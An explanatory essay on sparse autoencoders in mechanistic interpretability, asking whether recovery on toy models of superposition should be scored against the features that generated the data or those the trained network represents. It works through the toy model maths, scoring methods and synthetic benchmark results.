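# Should sparse autoencoders recover the features that generated the data or those a trained toy model represents?

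## How a toy experiment with a sparse autoencoder works, and where two lists of features arise

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another neural network, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain trained networks by working out what each component does. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. One explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in its activation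 space and letting the directions overlap. An SAE searches for those directions.

Nobody has a list of the features that are really in a language model, so researchers can't check whether the features an SAE finds are correct. They therefore also test SAEs on toy models, which are very small networks trained on synthetic data. Bricken and colleagues say that toy models, where they knew the ground truth, were crucial to their early progress.

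However, "ground truth" can refer to two lists. The *generating features* are the variables the researcher used to make the data. The *represented features* are the variables the trained network stores and uses in later computation, though researchers disagree about what counts as storing and using. A trained network may represent fewer variables than the researcher used, or different ones. The *recovered features*, which are the directions an SAE finds together with their activations, may then match the represented features and miss the generating features, or the reverse.

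### The toy model

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) introduced the toy model from which much of this work starts. Each input x is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, one for each generating feature. A feature might stand for a floppy ear in an image model or a particular famous person in a language model. To generate the data, the researcher sets each number to zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise draws it uniformly between 0 and 1. With S = 0.95, a given feature is nonzero in about one input in twenty.

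The toy model squeezes x into a shorter vector h of m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild x:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of n biases, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is a vector in the m-dimensional hidden space. In terms of these columns, the first equation reads

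h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

so each generating feature adds its own column to the hidden vector, scaled by its value. To produce output i, the model takes the dot product of h with that same column, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. This step is the readout. Putting the two equations together gives

x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term contains the value the model should return. The sum is interference, the contribution of the other features to the readout of feature i. It is zero for every input only if wᵢ is perpendicular to all the other columns, and a space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions.

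Training adjusts W and b to make the weighted squared error small:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The researcher assigns each feature an importance Iᵢ, and errors on more important features add more to the loss. The loss has no term that favors superposition. Without the ReLU, the trained model keeps the m most important features and ignores the others, however sparse the data. With the ReLU and sparse data, Elhage and colleagues found that the model stores more than m features in overlapping directions. Sparse features are seldom active together, so their contributions rarely add up. When only one feature is active, the ReLU sets all negative interference to zero, so it adds nothing to the loss. A negative bias can also push small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

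This setup is useful for testing an SAE because the researcher can read the columns directly from W. A column of length near 1 belongs to a feature that the model has stored, and a column of length near 0 belongs to one that it has dropped. Trained toy models often drop features.

### The autoencoder trained on top of it

Next the researcher freezes the toy model, passes many inputs through it, and keeps only the hidden vectors h. These vectors are the training data for the SAE. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, rewritten here with h as the input, the equations are

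f = ReLU(E(h − c) + a)

ĥ = Df + c

The units of an SAE are called latents, and the vector f has one entry for each. There are usually many more latents than hidden dimensions. The encoder matrix E and the bias a determine the activation fⱼ of latent j. Column j of the decoder matrix D, written dⱼ, is the direction that latent j adds to the reconstruction ĥ, in proportion to fⱼ. The bias c adds a constant offset to ĥ.

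Leaving the bias aside, the reconstruction has the form f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, which is the form in which the toy model built h from its columns. This resemblance is the basis for hoping that the SAE will end up with directions dⱼ equal to the columns wᵢ, and with activations fⱼ equal to the values xᵢ. The resemblance alone does not secure that result, because in m dimensions there are endlessly many ways to write h as a weighted sum of more than m directions. The SAE's loss has to select one of them:

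L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

averaged over the hidden vectors. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the latent activations and so favours explanations of h that use little total activation. The number λ sets the balance. Bricken and colleagues hold every decoder direction at length 1, and the penalty needs this constraint: without it, the SAE could halve all its activations, double all its decoder directions, and pay half as much for an identical reconstruction.

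The L1 penalty also makes the recovered values too small. Suppose one latent points exactly along h, and h has length ℓ. The loss is then (ℓ − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = ℓ − λ/2, so the latent's value is too low even though its direction is correct. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage on a toy model by fixing which latents were active and then refitting their magnitudes. Refitting raised the activations of an SAE with the L1 penalty by 22.5% but changed those of a TopK SAE by only 0.05%. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty. It keeps the k largest latent activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so L0, the number of latents active at once, is k or just below.

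Designs also differ in whether they tie the encoder to the decoder. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) ties them, so each latent detects a feature along the same direction it writes. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ because, in their trained SAEs, the encoder weights of similar latents tilt away from one another, which makes each latent less likely to activate on a neighbouring feature by mistake.

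### Coordinate, column and decoder direction

A sentence such as "latent 7 recovered feature 3" conflates three mathematical objects. The generating feature 3 is the third of the input's n coordinates. Training the toy model produces the column w₃, a vector in the m-dimensional hidden space. Training the SAE, in a separate run, produces the decoder direction d₇, which is also a vector in the hidden space. One can measure the angle between d₇ and w₃, but not between d₇ and the third input coordinate, because that coordinate belongs to a different space.

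A generating feature's direction in the hidden space comes from the particular trained network, not from the feature itself. To see this, let Q be any rotation of the hidden space, and replace W by QW. This rotates every column of W and every hidden vector, but the output, ReLU(WᵀQᵀQWx + b), is unchanged because QᵀQ is the identity. The data and the loss are also unchanged, yet an SAE would have to learn different directions. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) found a similar effect when they trained pairs of toy models that differed only in their random starting weights. The two models in a pair spread the same features over their neurons in different arrangements, even though these models apply the ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes individual neurons matter in a way they do not in the model above.

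The SAE receives only h, which the trained toy model computes from the inputs x. It does not receive x itself, the matrix W or the outputs x′. Saying that the SAE has recovered generating feature i can therefore only mean that some decoder direction dⱼ matches the column wᵢ and that the activation fⱼ follows the value xᵢ.

Because the SAE is trained without the network's output x′, it gets no information about which parts of h the readout uses. Bricken and colleagues point out that the features an SAE learns "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone", with no relevance to what the network does, so they tested how their features affect the language model's output. They also worried that stronger algorithms for finding sparse directions might extract features from the activations that the network itself cannot read. This is partly why they preferred the SAE, whose encoder,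 one linear map followed by a ReLU, is about as powerful as a layer of the network under study.

### Five features in two dimensions

The smallest instructive case has n = 5 and m = 2, so the hidden space can be drawn on a page. Elhage and colleagues found that with dense data, the model gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, with the columns pointing to the corners of a pentagon. When the features are equally important and each is active in 5% of inputs, the pentagon is regular.

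We take each column to have length 1. Neighbouring columns are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is cos 72° = 0.309. Columns that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart, so their dot product is cos 144° = −0.809. If only feature 1 is active, with value x₁, and every bias is −0.309, the readout gives the following.

| Output | Before the bias | After the bias and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | x₁ | x₁ − 0.309, or 0 if that is negative |
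| Features 2 and 5 (neighbours) | 0.309x₁ | 0 |
| Features 3 and 4 | −0.809x₁ | 0 |

Since x₁ is at most 1, the interference on the two neighbours never exceeds the size of the bias, so the ReLU sets both to 0. The bias also shrinks feature 1, so an input of 1 returns 0.691. Longer columns can offset this shrinkage. With columns of length 1.203 and a bias of −0.447, an input of 1 returns 1 and the neighbours still return 0, though an input of 0.5 returns only 0.28. Elhage and colleagues report a compromise in trained models, with a slight negative bias that leaves some positive interference and columns whose length compensates for the bias.

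In this example, the generating features and the represented features agree. There are five input coordinates, five columns of equal length and five outputs, and each output depends mainly on its own column. Five latents, each pointing along a different column, would match both lists.

The agreement depends on features usually being active one at a time. If each is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then 20.4% of inputs have exactly one active feature and 2.3% have two or more, so about nine in ten nonzero inputs have only one. When several features are active, different inputs can produce the same hidden vector h. For example, suppose features 1 and 3 both have the value 1. Their columns are 144 degrees apart, with the column of feature 2 halfway between them, so w₁ + w₃ = 0.618w₂. This is the same hidden vector that feature 2 would produce alone at 0.618. The toy model's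 readout, with unit columns and a bias of −0.309, returns 0.309 for feature 2 and 0 for features 1 and 3. No method that starts from h, including an SAE, can tell the two inputs apart.

### What the L1 penalty favours

A short inequality shows which explanations of a hidden vector the L1 penalty makes cheap. Assume that the decoder directions have length 1, that the SAE has no decoder bias, and that it reconstructs h exactly, so that h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … with no activation below zero. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths:

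‖h‖ = ‖Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ‖ ≤ Σⱼ ‖fⱼdⱼ‖ = Σⱼ fⱼ

The last step uses the unit length of each dⱼ. The right-hand side is the L1 penalty, so the penalty for a hidden vector h is never less than the length of h. Equality holds only when every active latent points in the same direction as h. A single latent along h, with activation ‖h‖, therefore gives the lowest possible penalty.

The penalty is always higher when two latents at an angle represent a hidden vector than when a single latent pointing along that vector does. If d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and both have activation 1, then h has length √2, about 1.414, and the penalty is 2. A single latent pointing along h would reconstruct it with a penalty of 1.414. The penalty therefore favors directions that coincide with hidden vectors the network produces, whether such a vector came from one generating feature or from several. An SAE can't assign a separate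 latent to every hidden vector because its dictionary is limited in size.

In the pentagon, the L1 penalty favours the columns as decoder directions. With only feature i active, h is xᵢwᵢ, and the lowest possible penalty for reconstructing it is xᵢ, which requires every active latent to point along wᵢ. A dictionary that reaches this minimum on all single-feature inputs must therefore contain all five columns. In the collision of features 1 and 3, the same dictionary can reconstruct h as features 1 and 3 with a penalty of 2, or as feature 2 with a penalty of 0.618. Minimising the penalty selects feature 2, which is not active in the input, although the toy model's readout also outputs feature 2.

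This result concerns the best code for h, which the SAE's one-layer encoder can only approximate. For latent i to return xᵢ exactly, its encoder row must have a dot product of 1 with wᵢ. For the latent to be zero when a neighbouring feature is active, the row's dot product with each neighbouring column must be zero or less. But the two neighbouring columns add up to 0.618wᵢ, so their dot products with the row add up to 0.618, and at least one of them is positive. The encoder therefore has the same leak as the toy model's readout. A negative bias reduces it in the same way, but also sets small values of xᵢ to zero.

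### How researchers score recovery

To judge whether an SAE has succeeded, a researcher compares it with a list of true features. The most common score uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1. For each true direction, the researcher finds the decoder direction with the highest cosine, then averages these maxima or counts how many exceed a threshold. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores each true feature by its nearest latent. Bal counts a feature as recovered if the best cosine, ignoring its sign, is at least 0.90.

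The threshold is hard to interpret unless we know how well an arbitrary direction would score. In the pentagon, the five columns and their opposites lie 36 degrees apart, so any direction in the plane is within 18 degrees of one of them, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.951. Every possible latent would therefore match some column under a threshold of 0.90 that ignores sign. Requiring a match for each of the five columns makes a good score less likely to occur by chance, but with enough latents in two dimensions this also becomes easy. The problem is smaller in larger hidden spaces, where random directions tend to be nearly perpendicular.

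A latent can also have a high cosine with a feature but never respond to it, because the cosine is computed from the decoder, while the encoder determines when the latent is active. On a toy model with 32 inputs and 8 hidden dimensions, Bal found that the best-matching latent was never active when its feature was present for 17 of 22 matched features in a poorly trained SAE and 2 of 22 in a well-trained one. One cause that better training does not remove is a pair of opposite columns. If w₂ = −w₁, a latent along w₁ has a sign-blind cosine of 1 with both columns, but its activation cannot go below zero, so it responds only to feature 1. The counts come from one small network in a single-author preprint, but the opposite-pair mechanism follows from the definitions.

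Matching activations avoids this failure. Longon and colleagues recorded the values of the generating features and the activations of the SAE latents over the same large set of inputs, then looked for the best match for each feature. Their toy models had 8, 16 or 32 hidden neurons and were trained on 64 features. In all of them, the latents matched the feature values better than the neurons did. Matching by correlation also does not penalize a latent for being uniformly too weak, but it does not show whether the network uses what the latent detects.

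*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three claims about a feature. The first is that some decoder can recover the feature's value from h. The second is that a method has identified the feature's direction, which the data may leave undetermined even when the value can be recovered. The third is that the feature plays a causal role, which a researcher can show only by intervening on it and observing a change in the network's behaviour. Cosine scores concern the direction, and activation matching concerns the value.

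Reconstruction error, which needs no list of true features, is a poor substitute for any of these. In Bal's experiments, a TopK SAE with k = 4 recovered all 22 features in each of three runs. With k = 13, the reconstruction error was about 34 times lower, but the SAE recovered only 11% of the features on average. The average input activates about one of the 22 features, so an SAE that can use thirteen latents per input can reconstruct h accurately from directions that don't correspond to any single feature.

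Every recovery score therefore depends on a list of features, and published work does not always use the same list. When researchers build activations directly from chosen directions, as in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), there is no trained network whose features could differ from those that generated the data. With a trained toy model, they have to choose between the two lists. Bal scored the SAE only against the features that the toy model had stored. Longon and colleagues gave their SAEs as many latents as there were generating features and compared the latents with the values in x, but they limited their conclusion to the features that the toy models represent. The original setup gives some reason to use the generating features, since Elhage and colleagues think of x as the activations of an imagined larger network with a neuron for every feature. But the SAE gets its data from the small network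 that a researcher trains, which may not store everything the imagined one would. When the two lists differ, should the score use the features that generated the data or those that the trained network represents?

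## Activations built directly from known features

The simplest way to test an SAE is without a toy model. The researcher picks n directions, decides how often and how strongly each is active, and adds up the active ones to make each activation vector h.

The toy model computes the same sum in its hidden layer, but training sets its directions, while here the researcher draws them, usually at random. No training step can drop a feature or merge it with another, so h contains every generating feature along its own direction, and the generating and represented features are the same by construction. This makes the design a control, because when an SAE misses a feature, the cause can't be that a network represented something else.

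### Two features per dimension

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge ran an early version of this test at Conjecture in 2022. They weren't sure it would work, because an SAE might plausibly have reconstructed the activations well from directions other than the ones they had used to build them.

They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the features. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to be active together. Each active feature received a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then trained SAEs with an L1 penalty and scored them by their average best cosine similarity with the true directions.

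The SAEs recovered the true directions, to the researchers' "slight surprise", as long as the penalty coefficient was in the right range, which was about 0.03 to 0.3 with 512 latents. Below that range, an SAE could reconstruct h accurately and still have the wrong directions. The number of latents mattered less. With the coefficient fixed at 0.1, SAEs with one to eight times as many latents as there were true directions recovered almost all of them.

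Larger dictionaries did need larger coefficients, partly because the loss averaged the activations over the latents instead of summing them. Doubling the number of latents therefore halved the penalty on each. In a later comment, one of the researchers called the averaging a mistake.

The same post also reports SAEs trained on a six-layer language model, whose true features are unknown. The Conjecture researchers had found three signs of good settings that can be checked without knowing the true features. One was the point at which latents start to die, meaning they stop activating on any input. All three signs looked different on the language model than on the synthetic data, so the researchers could not tell whether they had found the right features.

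They listed too little superposition in the synthetic data as one possible reason, and a reader similarly objected that two features per dimension was a very favourable ratio. He argued that a trained toy model would mostly store features at this ratio as pairs of opposite directions, which interfere little, but he later became less sure of this because random directions do not form such pairs. One of the researchers agreed that real networks probably have much stronger interference and that this probably explained a lot of the mismatch.

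### Thirty-two features per dimension

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* repeats the test with a much higher ratio: 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. The researchers compared TopK SAEs with three other types:

- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch instead of on each input, so some inputs get more active latents than others.
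- JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.
- Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents, so that the first few hundred, for example, must reconstruct h without the rest.

They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically reaches only about 0.35, so chance does not produce such matches. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than predicting the mean.

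| | All features equally common | Frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | about 0.67 | about 0.71 |
| Features recovered by these three | almost none (BatchTopK: 3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| Features recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

Two random unit vectors in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude 1/√100 = 0.1. If 20 features are active, each with the value 1, their interference along an inactive feature's direction is typically √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45. The dot product with h will therefore exceed 1, the average for an active feature, for roughly 40 of the 3,180 inactive features. An encoder that was given every true direction and kept the 20 features with the largest dot products would mostly keep inactive ones.

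The TopK result shows that an SAE can learn the directions anyway, since interference that hides a feature on one input can average out over the millions used in training. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the directions, so a lack of information does not explain why the other three types failed. The paper attributes TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for every input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions, but it does not test this explanation. In an appendix, it calls the success an artifact of the simplified data, because on a real language model a trained TopK SAE did little better than versions with random, frozen parts. That limits what the result implies for language models. On the synthetic data, though, SAEs with the same number of latents and the same target L0 recovered either nearly all of the features or nearly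 none.

When feature frequencies varied, the SAEs recovered mainly the most common features. The most common appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. Leaving out a rare feature adds very little to the average reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on a toy model to store it or on an SAE to use a latent for it. When an SAE trained on a toy model misses a feature, it is therefore hardest to tell which of the two left it out if the feature is rare.

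### An L0 that does not match the data

In that experiment, the SAEs had the correct L0. With a real network, nobody knows how many features are active at once, and researchers often treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that a wrong choice can change the directions an SAE learns. The features in its experiments are all perpendicular, so interference cannot explain the failure.

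Their smallest example has five features in 20 dimensions. Each is active in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature tends to be active together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Another SAE started from the correct solution but moved away from it when trained with an average L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first feature. With the correlation reversed, they took on a negative component instead.

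Minimising reconstruction error can make an SAE learn the wrong direction for a feature. Suppose two features, A and B, are perpendicular, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. B appears alone in half the inputs and together with A in the other half, and each feature has the value 1 when present. If the latent for B points exactly along B, the squared error is 0 when B is alone and 1 when A is also present, because the reconstruction omits A. If the latent tilts 32 degrees towards A, the errors become 0.28 and 0.10, so their sum falls from 1 to 0.38.

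Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the size of this effect with 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. They built an SAE by hand from the true directions and compared it with a trained one, both with an L0 of 5. The hand-built SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained one, whose latents mixed correlated features, had 2.73. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against L0, and the hand-built SAE would look worse on such a plot even though its directions are correct.

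An L0 that is too high also mixes features, though less severely. Many latents were still correct with an L0 of 18, whereas every latent was affected with an L0 of 5. Bal's toy model is a more extreme case of too high an L0, because only about one feature was active at a time and the TopK SAE used k = 13. That SAE reconstructed well but recovered few features.

Because the true L0 is unknown in practice, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate it. If each latent points along a single feature, most latents should have a dot product near zero with a typical input, since that input does not contain their features. These dot products grow if latents mix many features. They rank the dot products between inputs and decoder directions and look at a value well down the ranking, beyond the latents that should be active. In their 50-feature data, this value was lowest when L0 was 11, the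 correct setting. On two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the latents were most useful for detecting known concepts at roughly the same L0. The method assumes that features are nearly perpendicular. In a space as crowded as the one with 3,200 directions, even a correct dictionary would have large dot products with inputs that do not contain its features.

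### Structured data and fewer latents than features

Independent features are a poor imitation of language, where concepts depend on one another. *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark by the same two researchers, adds several kinds of structure at a larger scale. It has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and generates each activation vector as follows:

1. It draws correlated random numbers, one per feature, and activates the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. The thresholds give a Zipfian distribution of frequencies, in which a few features are very common and most are rare.
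2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and at most one child of the same parent can be active.
3. It gives each active feature a random strength, scales children by the strength of their parents, and adds up the directions with a constant offset.

On average, 34 features are active. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because the researchers believe that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. Such an SAE can't give every feature its own latent, and minimising squared error encourages it to mix features within latents. The researchers regard this as part of the problem that a good SAE should solve, but it means that a low score on the benchmark reflects the shortage of latents as well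 as the quality of the method.

They trained five types of SAE with L0 values from 15 to 45, and treated each latent as a detector for the feature nearest to it in direction. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of a latent's activations that occur when the feature is present with the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent activates. A perfect F1 is 1. The Matryoshka SAE scored highest, at about 0.88, even though it reconstructed the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored about the same. No SAE type came close to a perfect score at any L0.

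For comparison, the researchers trained a supervised linear classifier, or probe, for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, so a linear readout of h can detect these features almost perfectly. This fits the earlier rough calculation, which for 34 active features in 768 dimensions gives a typical interference of √(34/768), or about a fifth of the strength of an active feature, compared with nearly half in the 100-dimensional data. The result shows that most of the SAEs' errors on common features do not come from missing information. It doesn't prove that an unsupervised method could do as well as the probes, because the probes had labels and the SAEs did not.

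The ranking of SAE types is less certain, because *Sanity Checks* ran its own four SAEs on the same benchmark and got a different order. It measured recovery as the average best cosine similarity between true and learned directions.

| SAE type | Recovery, L0 = 20 | Recovery, L0 = 100 | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
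| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

Matryoshka comes last here but first in the benchmark's own results, which did not include plain TopK. The two groups used different scores and training settings. The benchmark's researchers also changed the part of the Matryoshka loss that revives dead latents, which they found helped most at low L0. That change may explain some of the gap at an L0 of 20, but probably not all of it at 100. Every type of autoencoder did better at 100 than at 20, although the true value, 34, is closer to 20. This is consistent with the finding that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high.

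The ranking also depends on the data. When the benchmark's researchers made the strengths of active features vary widely, the standard SAE with an L1 penalty matched the true directions best, a result they could not explain.

### A stronger encoder can do worse

If the one-layer encoder has trouble with interference, a more powerful one might help. A matching pursuit SAE uses such an encoder, which selects latents one at a time. It finds the decoder direction with the largest dot product with h, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder until it has made k selections. In principle, this should help with overlapping directions, because each subtraction also removes the interference that the selected feature causes.

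On the *SynthSAEBench* data, matching pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance of the five types but matched the true features poorly. To find out why, *SynthSAEBench* varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping L0 at 25. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlap more. As the overlap increased, matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed better but matched the true features less well, while the other SAEs reconstructed less well.

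The researchers conclude that these SAEs exploit the overlap. In a crowded space, some decoder direction will usually lie fairly close to whatever remains of h after the first few subtractions, whether or not the corresponding feature is active. Selecting it reduces the error, so training favors a dictionary that approximates these remainders well. Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder because a stronger one might find features that the network cannot read. Here a stronger encoder has another drawback, because it fits patterns that do not correspond to features.

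### When theory predicts full recovery

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to derive the conditions under which an SAE returns the generating features exactly. They assumed that h = Wx, that features are active independently of one another, and that the SAE has no biases, no L1 penalty, and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. Their first theorem states that if the true feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, an SAE with those directions as its dictionary has the lowest possible reconstruction error.

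Even such an SAE can return the wrong values. In one of their examples, two features have opposite directions and the values 1.0 and 0.8. Their contributions to h partly cancel and leave 0.2, so the SAE returns 0.2 for the first feature and 0 for the second. In another, three features have directions 120 degrees apart and the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Both SAEs would still get a perfect cosine score.

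According to their second and third theorems, an SAE can fully recover the features only if they are so sparse that almost every nonzero input contains just one of them, and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. If the SAE also has exactly as many latents as there are features, the correct solution is the only one.

These conditions are very restrictive. A space of m dimensions can hold at most 2m directions with no positive dot product between any two. The pentagon exceeds this limit, with five directions in two dimensions, and so do both of the crowded datasets described above.

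The theorems also have a problem because they leave out the sparsity penalty. Suppose an SAE has two opposite latents along each axis of the hidden space. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, it reconstructs every h without error, whatever the true features are, and the same holds if we rotate the axes. An SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions can therefore reach zero error with directions that have nothing to do with the features. This contradicts the uniqueness claim for that number of latents. It also contradicts the first theorem for polygons, because in the 120-degree example the true directions leave some error, while four latents in opposite pairs leave none. Ruling out such solutions requires an L1 penalty or a small k.

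Some experimental evidence supports the broader claim that sparser data make recovery easier. Cui and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from a toy model that had been trained on data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, and found that each latent mixed fewer generating features as the data became sparser. But toy models also store more features when the data are sparser, so the improvement may partly reflect a change in what the toy model represented.

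### What a missing feature can tell us

If an SAE trained on a toy model has no latent for one of the generating features, that is not enough evidence that the toy model dropped the feature, because BatchTopK missed 3,197 of 3,200 features that were certainly present. Similarly, if a latent combines two features, the toy model may have merged them, or the SAE may have mixed them because its L0 was too low or it had too few latents.

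Activations built from known features can serve as a control if they match the trained network's number of features, number of dimensions and feature frequencies. If the same SAE, with the same settings, finds nearly all the features in the control, then a miss on the trained network is more likely to be due to the network. That conclusion still needs evidence from the network itself, such as a column of W with a length near zero.

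*SynthSAEBench* argues that because SAEs fail even when every feature is a direction, the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, not in the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. The results show that SAEs are one source of failure. They can't show that SAEs are the only source in a language model, because the benchmark assumes the hypothesis rather than testing it.

The researchers also call the benchmark a lower bound, meaning that an SAE that fails on it is very unlikely to work on a real model. This holds only if the synthetic data are easier than real activations. One reason they may not be is that training can arrange a network's directions so that interference does little harm, as in the toy model's opposite pairs, while random directions overlap regardless of which features occur together. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of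 features, level of correlation or amount of superposition to imitate.

A reader of the Conjecture post asked why the researchers had not trained a toy model and applied the SAE to that. One of them answered that random directions in 256 dimensions are about as far apart as learned ones, so training a model would have added extra work for little benefit. That is reasonable if the aim is to test whether an SAE can find directions known to exist, but it leaves open which directions a network would learn and whether it would store each variable as a direction at all. These experiments also cannot test whether an SAE finds the features that a network uses, because no later layer takes h as input.

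## A toy model that leaves some features out

A trained toy model can drop features that its training data contain. Whether it stores a feature depends mainly on the feature's importance, the sparsity of the data and the number of hidden dimensions. An SAE trained on the model's hidden vectors can't find the dropped features, so its score depends on whether the researcher still counts them among the features it should recover.

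### Its own dimension, a shared one or none

To isolate the effects of importance and sparsity, Elhage and colleagues trained toy models with one more feature than dimensions. They varied the importance of the extra feature and the sparsity of all the features, and drew a phase diagram showing what happened to the extra feature at each setting. In the smallest version, two features compete for one dimension, so each column of W is a single number. The researchers compared the trained models with three candidate solutions:

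- W = [1, 0] stores the first feature and drops the second.
- W = [0, 1] stores the second feature and drops the first.
- W = [1, −1] stores both features in opposite directions.

We can calculate the expected loss of each candidate from the definitions. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let the first and second features have importance 1 and I, with no biases. The square of an active value averages 1/3, so the expected loss is Ip/3 if the model drops the second feature and p/3 if it drops the first. The opposite pair has no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU removes the negative interference. When both are active, h is x₁ − x₂, and each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the pair's expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

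If the second feature is the less important one, sharing therefore beats dropping it when p < 2I/(1 + I), which is about 67% for I = 0.5 and 18% for I = 0.1. At the boundary, the best W jumps directly from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change and found it both in the calculation and in the trained models.

With three features in two dimensions, all three outcomes occur. Let the extra feature have importance I and the other two importance 1. The model can drop the extra feature, pair it with one of the others, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension. Pairing the other two gives a loss of p²/3, while pairing the extra feature with one of them gives (1 + I)p²/6, so pairing the other two is better only if I is above 1.

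| Importance of the extra feature | Probability of being active | What the extra feature gets |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Any | Its own dimension |
| Below 1 | Below 2I/(1 + I) | A dimension shared with another feature |
| Below 1 | Above 2I/(1 + I) | Nothing |

These boundaries hold only for the candidates compared. Biases shift them, because a model with biases can output the average value of a feature it has dropped, which reduces the loss from dropping it. If the opposite pair keeps its biases at zero, the boundary for two equally important features in one dimension falls from p = 100% to p = 57%.

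The candidates also omit a solution that Tom McGrath described in a comment published with the original paper. Shi and colleagues report that he calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension without biases. When the data are dense and both features are important, both columns can settle near 0.71 with the same sign. The hidden value is then proportional to x₁ + x₂, and both outputs equal the average of x₁ and x₂. A single latent aligned with this hidden direction has a cosine of 1 with both columns, so it would count as recovering two features under a cosine score, although h contains only their sum.

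Whether a toy model represents a feature depends on the feature's frequency as well as its importance. Elhage and colleagues started from the regular pentagon of five equally important features and made one of them rarer. Its neighbours moved towards it, and once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, with the rare feature's column at zero.

### Five features, two of them stored

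In the pentagon, the generating features and the represented features agree. Dense data with the same five features, at different importances, give the simplest case in which they do not. The toy model stores the two most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. After a suitable rotation,

W = [ 1 0 0 0 0 ; 0 1 0 0 0 ]

and h = (x₁, x₂). Suppose an SAE has one latent along each of the two nonzero columns and its activations equal x₁ and x₂. It has recovered 2 of 5 generating features and 2 of 2 represented features. The first score suggests a poor SAE and the second a perfect one.

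No better SAE could raise the first score. The hidden vector is the sum of the terms xᵢwᵢ, and if w₃ is zero, the term x₃w₃ is zero whatever the value of x₃. Two inputs that differ only in x₃ therefore produce the same h. If the features are also independent of one another, h carries no information about x₃, and no function of h can predict x₃ better than a constant guess. More latents, more training data or a stronger encoder would not change this. (When features are correlated, the stored ones can give indirect evidence about a dropped one, but the dropped one still has no direction of its own.)

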